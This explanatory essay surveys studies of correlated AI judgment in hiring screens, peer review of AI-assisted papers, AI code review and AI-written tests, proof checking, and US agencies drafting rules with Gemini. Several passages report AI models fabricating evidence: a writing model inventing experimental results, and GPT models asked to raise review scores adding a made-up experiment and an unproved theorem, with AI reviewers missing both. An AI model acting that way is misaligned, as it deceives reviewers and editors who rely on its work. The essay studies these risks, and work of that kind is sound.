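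Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when employers choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable total. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof covers any number of employers and algorithms, but it assumes that no applicant has negative value and, roughly, that every ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. Half is a worst case, so the result is compatible with the tiny losses above. The result covers only the total value of the people hired and does not measure what happens to an applicant whom every employer turns down.

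### Ten applications and no recommendation

The best evidence on those applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The hiring company pymetrics gave the researchers records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained an algorithm to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The algorithm then recommended some applicants, and employers probably rejected most of the others.

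These algorithms were not language models, and they did not check AI-written drafts. The study is about repeated review by one supplier, so it can't show what happens when one model family both drafts and reviews.

Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. The researchers calculated the rate expected by chance as if ten different people had each sent one of the ten applications, with each position keeping its real rejection rate. For every number of applications they compared, the observed rate of total rejection was higher than this baseline. This is called outcome homogenization, in which the same people get the same result from many decision-makers more often than they would if the decisions were independent.

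On average, the algorithms declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. If every position did so independently at that rate, about one person in 6,000 would get no recommendation from ten applications, compared with the 4% observed. This calculation is rough, and the true baseline is higher because some positions are much more selective. Still, chance alone would produce 4% only if each position declined to recommend about 72% of its applicants. The 4% is about 21 people, because only 522 applied to exactly ten positions. There is far more data on people who applied to four. Of those 35,712 people, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% under the same rough calculation.

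Part of the explanation is that Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could affect applications to several employers. Forty-two of the algorithms also served more than one employer, although few people applied to two employers that shared an algorithm.

However, the excess doesn't prove that the algorithms made mistakes, because careful employers working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. This is Eckhardt and Lee's problem of uneven difficulty again. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so they can show correlated decisions but not correlated errors.

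They compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as chance would predict. The comparison is limited evidence that the shared supplier is the cause, because the earlier researchers had made their fictitious applicants equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject.

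The team's simulation gives better evidence of whether these applicants had any chance. Pymetrics ran 939 real applicants through 495 of its algorithms, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. Because people don't apply for every kind of job, the researchers also limited each person to algorithms linked to their actual choices through other applicants. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

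Employers that screen with language models may create the same problem even if they buy from different companies. The nine screeners in Pagan and colleagues' study came from four developers but ranked the candidates in almost the same order, with an average correlation of more than 0.9. Much of that agreement may be correct. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also shared many of their errors when scoring résumés, so if one model underrates an applicant, another company's model may underrate the same applicant.

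## Scientific papers written and reviewed with AI

In scientific peer review, as in hiring, the two sides choose their AI tools separately. The large machine-learning conferences publish many of their papers and reviews, so researchers can study real decisions as well as simulated ones. Three or four reviewers typically score each paper. An area chair, who acts as an editor, then weighs the reviews and writes a meta-review recommending acceptance or rejection.

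### How common AI text has become

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and collected 76,139 reviews. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use of AI and holds them responsible for what it produces. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, used a detector to estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews entirely and contributed to more than half, and that about 9% of the papers were mostly AI text. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector. In an outside check, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-generated. The detector had classed 50 of them as fully AI-generated and two as fully human.

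The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) applied two policies on AI use to its 2026 reviews. One banned AI. The other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that the AI-text detector Pangram classed 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the looser policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using it in a way that policy prohibited. The true rate of rule-breaking is uncertain, because some reviewers may not have admitted prohibited use and detectors can mistake polished human writing for AI text.

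AI text in papers is increasing quickly. NeurIPS (2026), another leading conference, checked samples of 996 papers from its track on evaluations and datasets using Pangram, a detector that splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and scores it by the percentage of windows flagged. The share of papers scoring at least 50% rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. Among position papers, which argue for a point of view, the share scoring 100% rose from 8.2% to 28.2%. A score of 100% means that AI text appears throughout a paper, but AI may not have written every word. With windows of about 100 words, only 2.2% of the 2026 position papers scored 100%. The track allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and its chairs rejected 178 papers without review.

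None of these figures identifies the models involved, so they can't show how often a paper and its review came from one family.

### Do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for favouritism in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They used a simpler detector, which treats a text as a mixture of human and AI vocabulary:

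(1 − α)P + αQ

Here P is how often each word appears in human writing, Q is how often it appears in AI writing, and α is the AI share that best fits the text. The researchers counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if α was above 15%. By this measure, 26.65% of the reviews and 3.31% of the papers at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted.

The main comparison used submissions to ICLR 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also makes rejected papers public. On a ten-point scale, human-written papers averaged 5.12 in human reviews and 5.37 in AI-assisted reviews, a difference of 0.25. AI-assisted papers averaged 4.15 and 4.78, a difference of 0.63. Both kinds of paper scored higher in AI-assisted reviews, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Controlling for each paper's subject area barely changed this figure.

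A pattern that looks like favouritism can appear even when no reviewer is influenced by who or what wrote a paper. Suppose every paper is either weak or sound, and that 20% of human-written papers are weak, compared with 60% of AI-assisted papers. Human reviewers give weak papers 3 and sound papers 6. AI-assisted reviewers also give sound papers 6, but they are too lenient with weak papers and give them 4.

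| Invented example | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

The score of 4.2, for example, is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6. AI-assisted papers seem to receive an extra 0.4 points of leniency, which is the one point of leniency towards weak papers multiplied by the difference between the two shares of weak papers (0.6 − 0.2). If the table included only weak papers or only sound ones, the extra leniency would be zero. Differences in quality also distorted the obvious measure of bias in the four-family experiment.

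To gauge paper quality in the real data, Sharma and colleagues picked one human review of each paper at random, sorted the papers by its score, and left that review out of the comparison. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of those that scored 3 or below and 2.2% of those that scored 8 or above. AI-assisted reviews gave the lowest-scoring group about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, but the gap was close to zero for better papers.

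The researchers then compared reviews of the same paper, which removes differences between papers. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher than in human reviews for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for human-written papers. The difference between these two gaps had shrunk to 0.096 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058). It was also not significant in any of four quality groups, and it was negative in one.

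Leniency towards weak papers explains this remainder better than it explains the original 0.38. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in the lowest quality group, compared with 27.5% of the human-written ones. Multiplying that difference by a leniency of 0.45 gives 0.11, close to the 0.096 found within papers. The rest of the original figure probably came from other differences between papers. For example, the AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reviews may have been better than those that did not.

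A small preference could still exist. The four groups contained only 333 AI-assisted papers. When the researchers compared different papers of middling quality, they still found extra leniency of about 0.5. Among accepted papers the estimate was 0.134, but the 95% interval, from −0.120 to 0.387, included the original figure. The detector could not tell which model anyone had used, so the study tests for a preference for AI-assisted writing in general, not for writing from the reviewer's own model family.

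### Reviews with no human involved

People who review with AI can overrule it, so Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews to see how it scores papers on its own. It gave almost every ICLR 2025 paper between 6 and 7, regardless of what human reviewers thought of the paper. Relative to human scores, its scores were 0.625 points higher for AI-assisted papers than for human-written ones. But giving every paper 6.5 would produce the same pattern, because human reviewers give AI-assisted papers lower scores. In three samples made up entirely or mostly of accepted papers, the difference was between −0.04 and 0.03 points.

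The narrow range of scores is a more serious problem than the apparent favouritism, because a reviewer that recommends nearly everything gives an editor very little information. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models can also score papers generously. In a test by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave papers an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

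Meta-reviews showed a different pattern. About 49% of those at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted by the 15% measure. Among papers with similar reviewer scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the meta-review was AI-assisted. The published margin of error is too narrow for a regression on about 19,000 papers, so the size of this effect is less certain than that margin implies. Yet when GPT-4o wrote meta-reviews by itself, it recommended accepting only 44 of 230 papers (19.1%), whereas the conference accepted 107 (46.5%). The chairs were evidently not just copying a model's verdict. They may have used AI more often to write up acceptances, which need less detailed criticism, or the more lenient chairs may have been more likely to use it.

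### A simulation that found favouritism

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated both the writing and the reviewing of papers. The study compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions with 100 papers on the same topics produced by two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied the ideas for the AI papers, reviewed all 200, playing three reviewers and an area chair. The simulation accepted papers with an average score of at least 6. The AI papers averaged 6.21 and the human ones 5.94. Because many scores were close to 6, this small difference had a large effect on acceptance, with 78% of the AI papers accepted and 49% of the human ones.

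On three of the topics, DeepSeek scored the DeepSeek papers 0.26 points higher than the human ones. GPT-4o also scored them higher, by 0.18 points, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, by 0.35, so DeepSeek's higher scores probably did not come from a preference for its own family's papers.

To check whether the AI papers were better, people read the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps without knowing which papers were written by AI. In only 30 verdicts, they preferred the human paper 17 times (56.7%) and the AI paper 10 times (33.3%), with three ties. The AI papers also had an unfair advantage with the AI reviewers. To save time and money, the researchers had the writing model predict its experimental results instead of running any experiments, so it could invent cleaner results than the real ones in the human papers. The AI reviewers may have favored the AI papers because they failed to detect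 the invented results, rather than because they preferred AI prose.

A separate test gives better evidence that wording affects scores. When a model polished 40% of the text in a set of human-written papers, with instructions to preserve the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

Li and colleagues also found that the more often a human paper's abstract used critical language, such as "risk", "bias" and "failure", the lower the AI reviewer tended to score the paper. AI papers that used these words more often tended to score higher, perhaps because the model framed the same topics more positively. These are only correlations, since the researchers did not change a paper's tone while keeping its substance the same. After five rounds of AI-guided revision, 5% of the human papers still scored below 6, including one that ICLR had accepted in 2024.

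The simulation results and the conference data are compatible because they describe different situations. Sharma and colleagues studied people who could correct or ignore the AI, and papers in which AI might have supplied little more than 15% of the text. In the simulation, models did everything. At a real conference, authors choose whether to use AI, and those with weaker papers seem to use it more, so researchers have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of weak research. A simulation removes that choice, but papers assigned the same topic can still differ in quality.

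A randomised experiment can avoid this problem, and ICML 2026 ran one comparing a ban on AI use with a looser policy that let reviewers use AI to read papers and polish reviews. Reported AI use was 22.5% under the ban and 91.5% under the looser policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32, so these uses of AI probably have little effect on scores. Neither policy let reviewers have a model judge a paper, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of review that *LLM-REVal* simulated.

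### Sameness and rewritten papers

Baumann and colleagues measured how alike AI reviews are. They converted each ICLR 2026 review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its language and meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, while the average for all other reviews was 0.467. The difference was small (0.29 standard deviations), and it halved when the researchers compared reviews of similar length.

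The difference was much larger when GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reviewed the same 60 papers. Their reviews of a paper had a similarity of 0.882, against 0.811 for human reviews. When the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, the figures were 0.835 and 0.658. Some of this similarity came from giving both models the same instructions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, but no five-word phrase appeared in more than 0.8% of the AI-generated reviews sampled from the real conference.

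The two models come from rival companies, but their scores had a correlation of 0.49. For two human reviewers, the correlation was 0.14 on the same papers and 0.18 across the conference. Some of the models' agreement may be correct, so treating all of it as shared error would understate the effective number of votes.

Baumann and colleagues compared review scores with the conference's final decisions to test whether the models agreed because they were right. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82.2% of the time and the higher average AI score 71.0% of the time. Most papers had more human than AI reviews, which makes the human average more reliable. Among papers with at least two of each, the figures were 79.8% for human scores and 75.1% for AI scores. But the chairs had read these reviews before deciding, so the comparison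 partly measures which reviews they trusted.

Shared preferences also make AI reviewers easier to manipulate. Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 the source files of 60 papers along with an AI review of each, and told them to rewrite the papers for a higher score. This cost about 25 cents per paper and involved no new experiments. Across four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The papers also became more alike.

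The researchers attribute the gains to style, but the models were also instructed to address every weakness and add missing content. In a manual check of five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, one rewrite contained an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, and another contained a new theorem without a proof. Some of the gain may therefore have come from clearer writing and some from false evidence that the reviewers missed.

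GPT reviewers raised their scores for the rewritten papers more than Claude did, which fits a preference for writing from their own model family. But only GPT models rewrote the papers, so GPT reviewers may instead be more easily swayed by any rewriting. A crossed design, in which Claude also rewrote the papers, could distinguish the two explanations.

### What an editor loses

Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out, but AI reviewers tend to make the same ones, so a trick that fools one may fool the others.

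An editor can also use disagreement as a warning. Suppose 100 papers each have a serious flaw, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it. With three independent reviewers, at least one notices the flaw in about 66 papers (100 × (1 − 0.7³)). In 63 of these, the reviewers disagree, so the editor knows to read the paper closely or ask for another opinion. If all three reviews come from models that detect exactly the same flaws, they catch the flaw in 30 papers and miss it in 70. The reviews never disagree, so they give the editor no reason to look again at those 70.

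Real AI reviews are not identical, so the loss would be smaller. But chairs do seem to use disagreement between reviewers. Sharma and colleagues found that, among papers with the same average score, those with more varied scores were less likely to be accepted. A chair used to human reviewers may also read too much into agreement between AI reviews. Independent praise from three people is strong evidence for a paper because people seldom agree.

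Some human disagreement is noise. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS in which a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Human reviewers can also miss the same flaw. Kim and colleagues, in their ICML study, cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement that AI reviewing removes would have helped an editor.

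An AI review can still be better than a human one. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews of 124 papers by well-paid experts. A GPT-5.5 judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews, which contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Because AI judges may like AI prose, they also tested the result with the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. But they compared individual reviews and did not measure the effect of a whole journal switching to AI. A second review from the same model might repeat much of the first, even if the first was good. The AAAI-26 conference avoided this by adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, so its chairs could still see where the human reviewers disagreed.

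## Computer code written and reviewed by AI

Many AI coding tools label their work, so AI authorship is easier to trace in code than in conference records, which rarely show which model wrote a paper or its review. Researchers can also check a program for errors by running it, without relying on anyone's judgment. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a person or an AI agent proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, which people or AI tools can review before the change becomes part of the project.

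### Who reviews AI-written changes

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million AI-written changes from January 2024 to April 2026. AI products reviewed at least 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The reviewer was the same product that had written the change in 208,145 cases and a different one in 45,269, including 4,773 changes reviewed by both. The study found fewer than 100 cases of AI reviewing AI-written changes in the first quarter of 2025 and about 80,000 in the third.

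| Product that wrote the change | Changes with an AI review | Reviewed by the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 173,957 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 68,848 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 4,982 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 2,052 | 0.5% |
| Amazon Q | 583 | 91.8% |

Copilot's reviews of its own changes make up 80% of the same-product total, so that total mostly reflects how people use one product.

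Product names don't always identify the model family, because one product may run several models and several products may run the same one. Amazon Q, for example, was running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Zietsman (2026) tested it in *The Specification as Quality Gate*. If Amazon Q reviewed a change written by Claude Code, the GitHub study would count two different products, even if a Claude model did both jobs. Public records rarely include the underlying model, so the study can't show how many reviews came from the same model family that wrote the code.

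Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58% to 65% more comments per change on their own code than on other products' code, so there is no sign that they simply approve their own work. But the changes may have differed in size and type, a few heavily discussed changes produced most of the gap, and the researchers did not check whether the comments were correct.

People take part in only a minority of reviews of AI-written code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied popular projects that had both AI-written and human-written changes. Among changes with a recorded review, 57.6% of the AI-written ones and 52.9% of the human-written ones had only AI reviewers. The difference was larger for reviews with no AI involved, which covered 8.1% of the AI-written changes and 25.2% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written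 changes were instructions to an AI tool, not comments on the code. Some people approve changes without commenting, so the records probably understate how often a person looked.

### Bugs in a model's own code

Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, tested whether AI reviewers find fewer bugs in code written by their own model family. He collected 500 changes by Claude Code and 500 by Codex, which together contained about 1,500 verified bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every change three times, and an AI judge matched their comments to the list of bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 found 60.0% of the serious bugs in Codex's code and 53.7% of those in Claude Code's. GPT-5.5 found 62.0% of the serious bugs in Claude Code's code and 50.5% of those in Codex's.

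The models reviewed both their own code and each other's, so differences in their reviewing ability and in the difficulty of the bugs cancel out. On average, they found 61.0% of the serious bugs in each other's code and 52.1% in their own.

Caridad works for Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, and his post promotes a new feature that sends each change to a model other than the one that wrote it. He gives no margins of error. GPT-5.5 found very few bugs until he told it to aim for seven to ten comments, so the results depend partly on the instructions. The list also can't include bugs that nobody noticed, which are the ones a shared blind spot would be most likely to hide.

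He explains the gap by saying that models tend to miss the types of bug they tend to write. For example, "missing behavior" accounted for 35.1% of the bugs in Claude's changes and 24.2% of those in Codex's, and GPT-5.5 found it more often than Opus did (69.0% against 63.3%). But going by his own figures, this seems to explain only a small part of the gap. If each reviewer found a fixed share of each type of bug, no matter who wrote the code, the different mixes of bugs would produce a gap of about 0.6 points, not 8.9. Most of the effect, if it is real, must come from differences between bugs of the same type.

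In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment on the same two models. Each model wrote programs for 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed both its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer couldn't run the code. It had to return either the original draft or a corrected version, and hidden tests checked whether that program was correct.

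| Writer | Reviewer | Correct drafts | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |

Claude was the best reviewer of GPT's drafts, and GPT was the worst reviewer of Claude's. Claude was much better at these problems, so ability explains most of the pattern. Averaging over both writers and both reviewers removes the effect of ability, as in Greptile's test. The mixed pairs fixed 29 wrong drafts and the same-model pairs fixed 24, which weakly supports Greptile's result. But the mixed pairs also broke 18 correct drafts, compared with nine for the same-model pairs, and ended up with slightly fewer correct programs (200 against 204). Reviewers had to return a whole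 program, which may have encouraged needless rewriting. A reviewer that could only approve or reject drafts would not break any, although it might reject good code.

Song's experiment with planted errors had a similar result on its ten code files. An outside model found 40.0% of the errors, compared with 36.7% for a fresh session of the model that wrote the code. But only 35.6% of the outside model's findings matched a planted error, compared with 46.9% of the fresh session's. The outside model did much better on tutorials, so the best reviewer may depend on the kind of document. Song did not test these differences for significance.

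Several reviewers find more bugs than one, whoever wrote the code. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (2026) tested eight models from five providers on real work from one software team, with 154 confirmed defects. Each of 87 defects (56.5%) was found by only one model. One provider covered 33.6% of the defects, and adding a second raised this to 57.1%. Two independent reviewers who each found 33.6% would cover 55.9%, so the providers look almost perfectly independent, but they are probably less independent than that. If the team built its list of defects by reconciling the models' reports, as the study's description suggests, the list leaves out every defect that all the models missed. The study also couldn't establish whether repeated reviews by the same model vary, so some of the gain from adding a second provider might have come from reviewing the code twice.

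Favouritism towards their own work seems to play little part in how models judge code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between their own solutions to basic Python problems and another model's, and a neutral model judged the same pairs. The paper reports no significant preference for a judge's own code after surface differences in style were removed. If models do miss more of their own bugs, a shared blind spot is a more likely reason than favouritism.

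### Tests that repeat the mistake

Programmers usually check code with tests, which run the program on some input and compare the output with an expected answer. AI agents often write both the program and its tests. If an agent misreads the requirement, both can contain the same mistake.

Suppose the benefits office's policy is to pay households with an income of £300 a week or less. A model misreads this as "under £300", writes the program accordingly, and then writes three tests.

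| Weekly income | Correct decision | Program's decision | Answer the test expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £299 | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pass |
| £300 | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pass |
| £301 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pass |

All three tests pass, and they cover the right incomes. The second is worse than having no test, because it will fail if anyone corrects the program.

The model can make this mistake by copying the expected answer from the program or by misreading the policy a second time. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the first effect using faulty programs that five models had written from task descriptions. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of the code caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

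Writing the tests first therefore helps, but it still leaves about three-quarters of the faults undetected. The study deliberately used hard cases, excluding programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, so everyday detection rates may be higher. AI-written tests can miss faults even when they use the right inputs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supplied inputs known to trigger the faults, along with explicit descriptions of the correct behaviour, and the tests still caught at most about 30%. A test with the right input catches the fault if it also specifies the correct output, so the AI-written tests must often have specified the wrong one.

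Wrong tests can last for years in a project. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults that the projects' own tests missed in 145 past changes to three Python projects. They had a model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, as the £300 test does, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Ordinary test-writing tools would have discarded the revealing tests, because they keep a test only if it passes on the current code. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still enforced their fault. A developer who fixes such a fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

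Adding more tests from the same source has a limit, for the same reason that adding judges to a panel does. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, adapt the formula for the effective number of votes. If each test catches a given fault with probability p, and the tests' results have an average correlation of ρ, the chance of catching the fault with any number of tests is limited to roughly:

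1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

If p and ρ are both 0.1, the chance of catching the fault is limited to about 65%, whereas 50 independent tests would catch it more than 99% of the time. In the researchers' experiments, detection also leveled off below 100% as they added tests.

Some developers take a vote instead of relying on one model's expected answers. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several AI-written programs on each test input and took the most common output as the right answer. On 500 problems with known answers, a vote among four programs by DeepSeek-R1 gave the right output 89.91% of the time. Using two programs by DeepSeek and two by Qwen3 raised this to 92.55%, removing about a quarter of the errors with the same number of programs. Doubling the mixed group to eight programs added only another 0.4 percentage points.

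The researchers did not test four Qwen programs, so the gain may come from Qwen's ability rather than from the mixture. Scores also depend on the choice of problems. In another of the paper's tests, on a sample of 500 problems from the same collection, four DeepSeek programs scored 94.39% by themselves. People also checked 150 of the paper's AI-written problems and found that the voted answers were wrong for 12.7%. Nearly all of the wrong answers were blank, presumably because the programs had all printed nothing, which counted as agreement.

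### Running the code and proving it correct

When a model reads a program and approves it, it is predicting what the program will do. Running the program shows what it actually does on a given input. If the program rejects a household with an income of £300, that result doesn't depend on any model's training or preferences.

Type checks provide more limited evidence. A type checker applies fixed rules to the code without running it, and rejects mistakes such as adding a date to a sum of money. A formal proof goes much further because it can cover every possible input. Someone first writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. If a model writes an invalid proof, a sound checker will reject it.

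These methods still depend on somebody choosing what to check. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong when judged by stricter tests and a further check. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, but even at the best setting they accepted 45% of the wrong changes. That figure may overstate their errors, because for 32 of the 55 the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

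Reviewers also run little code, even when they can. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that the best review agent, which used Claude Opus 5, ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. Bugs that human reviewers had missed were evidently harder for the agent to find too. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people noticed only after accepting a change, compared with 79.6% of those they had caught beforehand.

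Proofs that a program is correct depend on the software around it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer tested a data-compression program with many unusual inputs. The program came with proofs in the language Lean, and he found no error in the parts they covered. But he found a memory error in Lean's own supporting software, which the proofs relied on, and another weakness in a part of the program that had no specification.

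Proof checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have that bug but had a different one. The researcher Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect well against accidents, but less well against an attacker who knows both bugs.

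A wrong specification is a more ordinary danger, and even experts can write one. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in a formally verified encryption library, two of them in the mathematical specification. The company is in a public dispute with the library's makers, who had said that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

Reviewers from different families may not notice a wrong or missing specification either. Zietsman planted five bugs that broke specialist rules and showed the code, without the rules, to four AI reviewers from three model families. One bug broke a medical coding rule that certain codes for external causes, such as accidents, can't be a patient's main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed it in each of their five reviews. Another bug swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini caught it every time, but Claude always described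 the swapped figures as the correct rule.

Tests based on the written rules caught all five bugs. Zietsman acknowledges that this comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because the tests targeted bugs whose location was already known. But it does show that the reviewers lacked a statement of the rule to compare with the code. Another model could supply one only if it happened to have learned the rule.

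Suppose the model in the benefits office also writes the specification, and again writes "under £300". The program runs without errors and passes its type checks, and a valid proof shows that it pays every household under £300 and no others. Households on exactly £300 still lose their benefit. To catch the mistake, someone has to work out the right decision for £300 from the policy itself, without looking at the program or the specification.

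## US federal agencies drafting rules and sorting comments with AI

US agencies can't try out a regulation before it takes effect, but they have to publish most new rules as proposals and ask the public what is wrong with them. The people who reply are a valuable check because they had no part in the draft. That check loses much of its value if the model that drafted the rule also sorts and summarises their objections.

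### From proposal to court

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency first publishes a proposed rule with a preamble, which explains the rule and the evidence for it. Anyone can then comment. The agency must respond to significant comments, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were right, and it publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) usually reviews important rules twice, before the proposal is published and before the final rule is.

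Opponents can then sue. Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and Phillips and Moffa (2026) explain in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* that preambles have grown enormously as a result. A court can strike down a rule because the agency failed to answer a significant comment, even if only one person made it.

AI now enters this process when agencies write the proposal, when they sort the comments and, in some plans, when they draft the replies.

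### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to use a version of Google's Gemini to write regulations. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before, where the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking on a topic suggested by the audience, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing.

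The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, and that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan also called DOT the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI. Two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

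In July 2026, DOT's deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said that AI was speeding up the department's rulemaking and could help staff digest and answer the tens of thousands of comments that complicated rules attract (Bordoloi, 2026, *DOT Expands AI Use to Accelerate Modernization and Air Traffic Upgrades*). By August, DOT's published plans included an AI agent that sorts comments into categories and detects their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a similar tool to judge whether commenters support a proposal, oppose it or are neutral, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, in *Some First Principles on Large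 Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) requires a qualified employee to review and validate any AI results that go into a "final DOT action document". The policy doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether the requirement covers a proposed rule or a summary of comments. The policy also may not be in force yet, because it has an August date at the top but gives its effective date as a placeholder, "JULY XX, 2026".

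### One family on both sides?

There appears to be no public record of one model family both drafting a rule and sorting the comments on it. DOT has Gemini for drafting and an AI agent for sorting comments, but the published accounts don't name the agent's model. The department began moving its staff to Google's office software in 2025, according to *Experimental to operational*, a Google-sponsored page from Government Executive. That would make Gemini a convenient choice for both jobs, but it isn't evidence that the agent uses Gemini.

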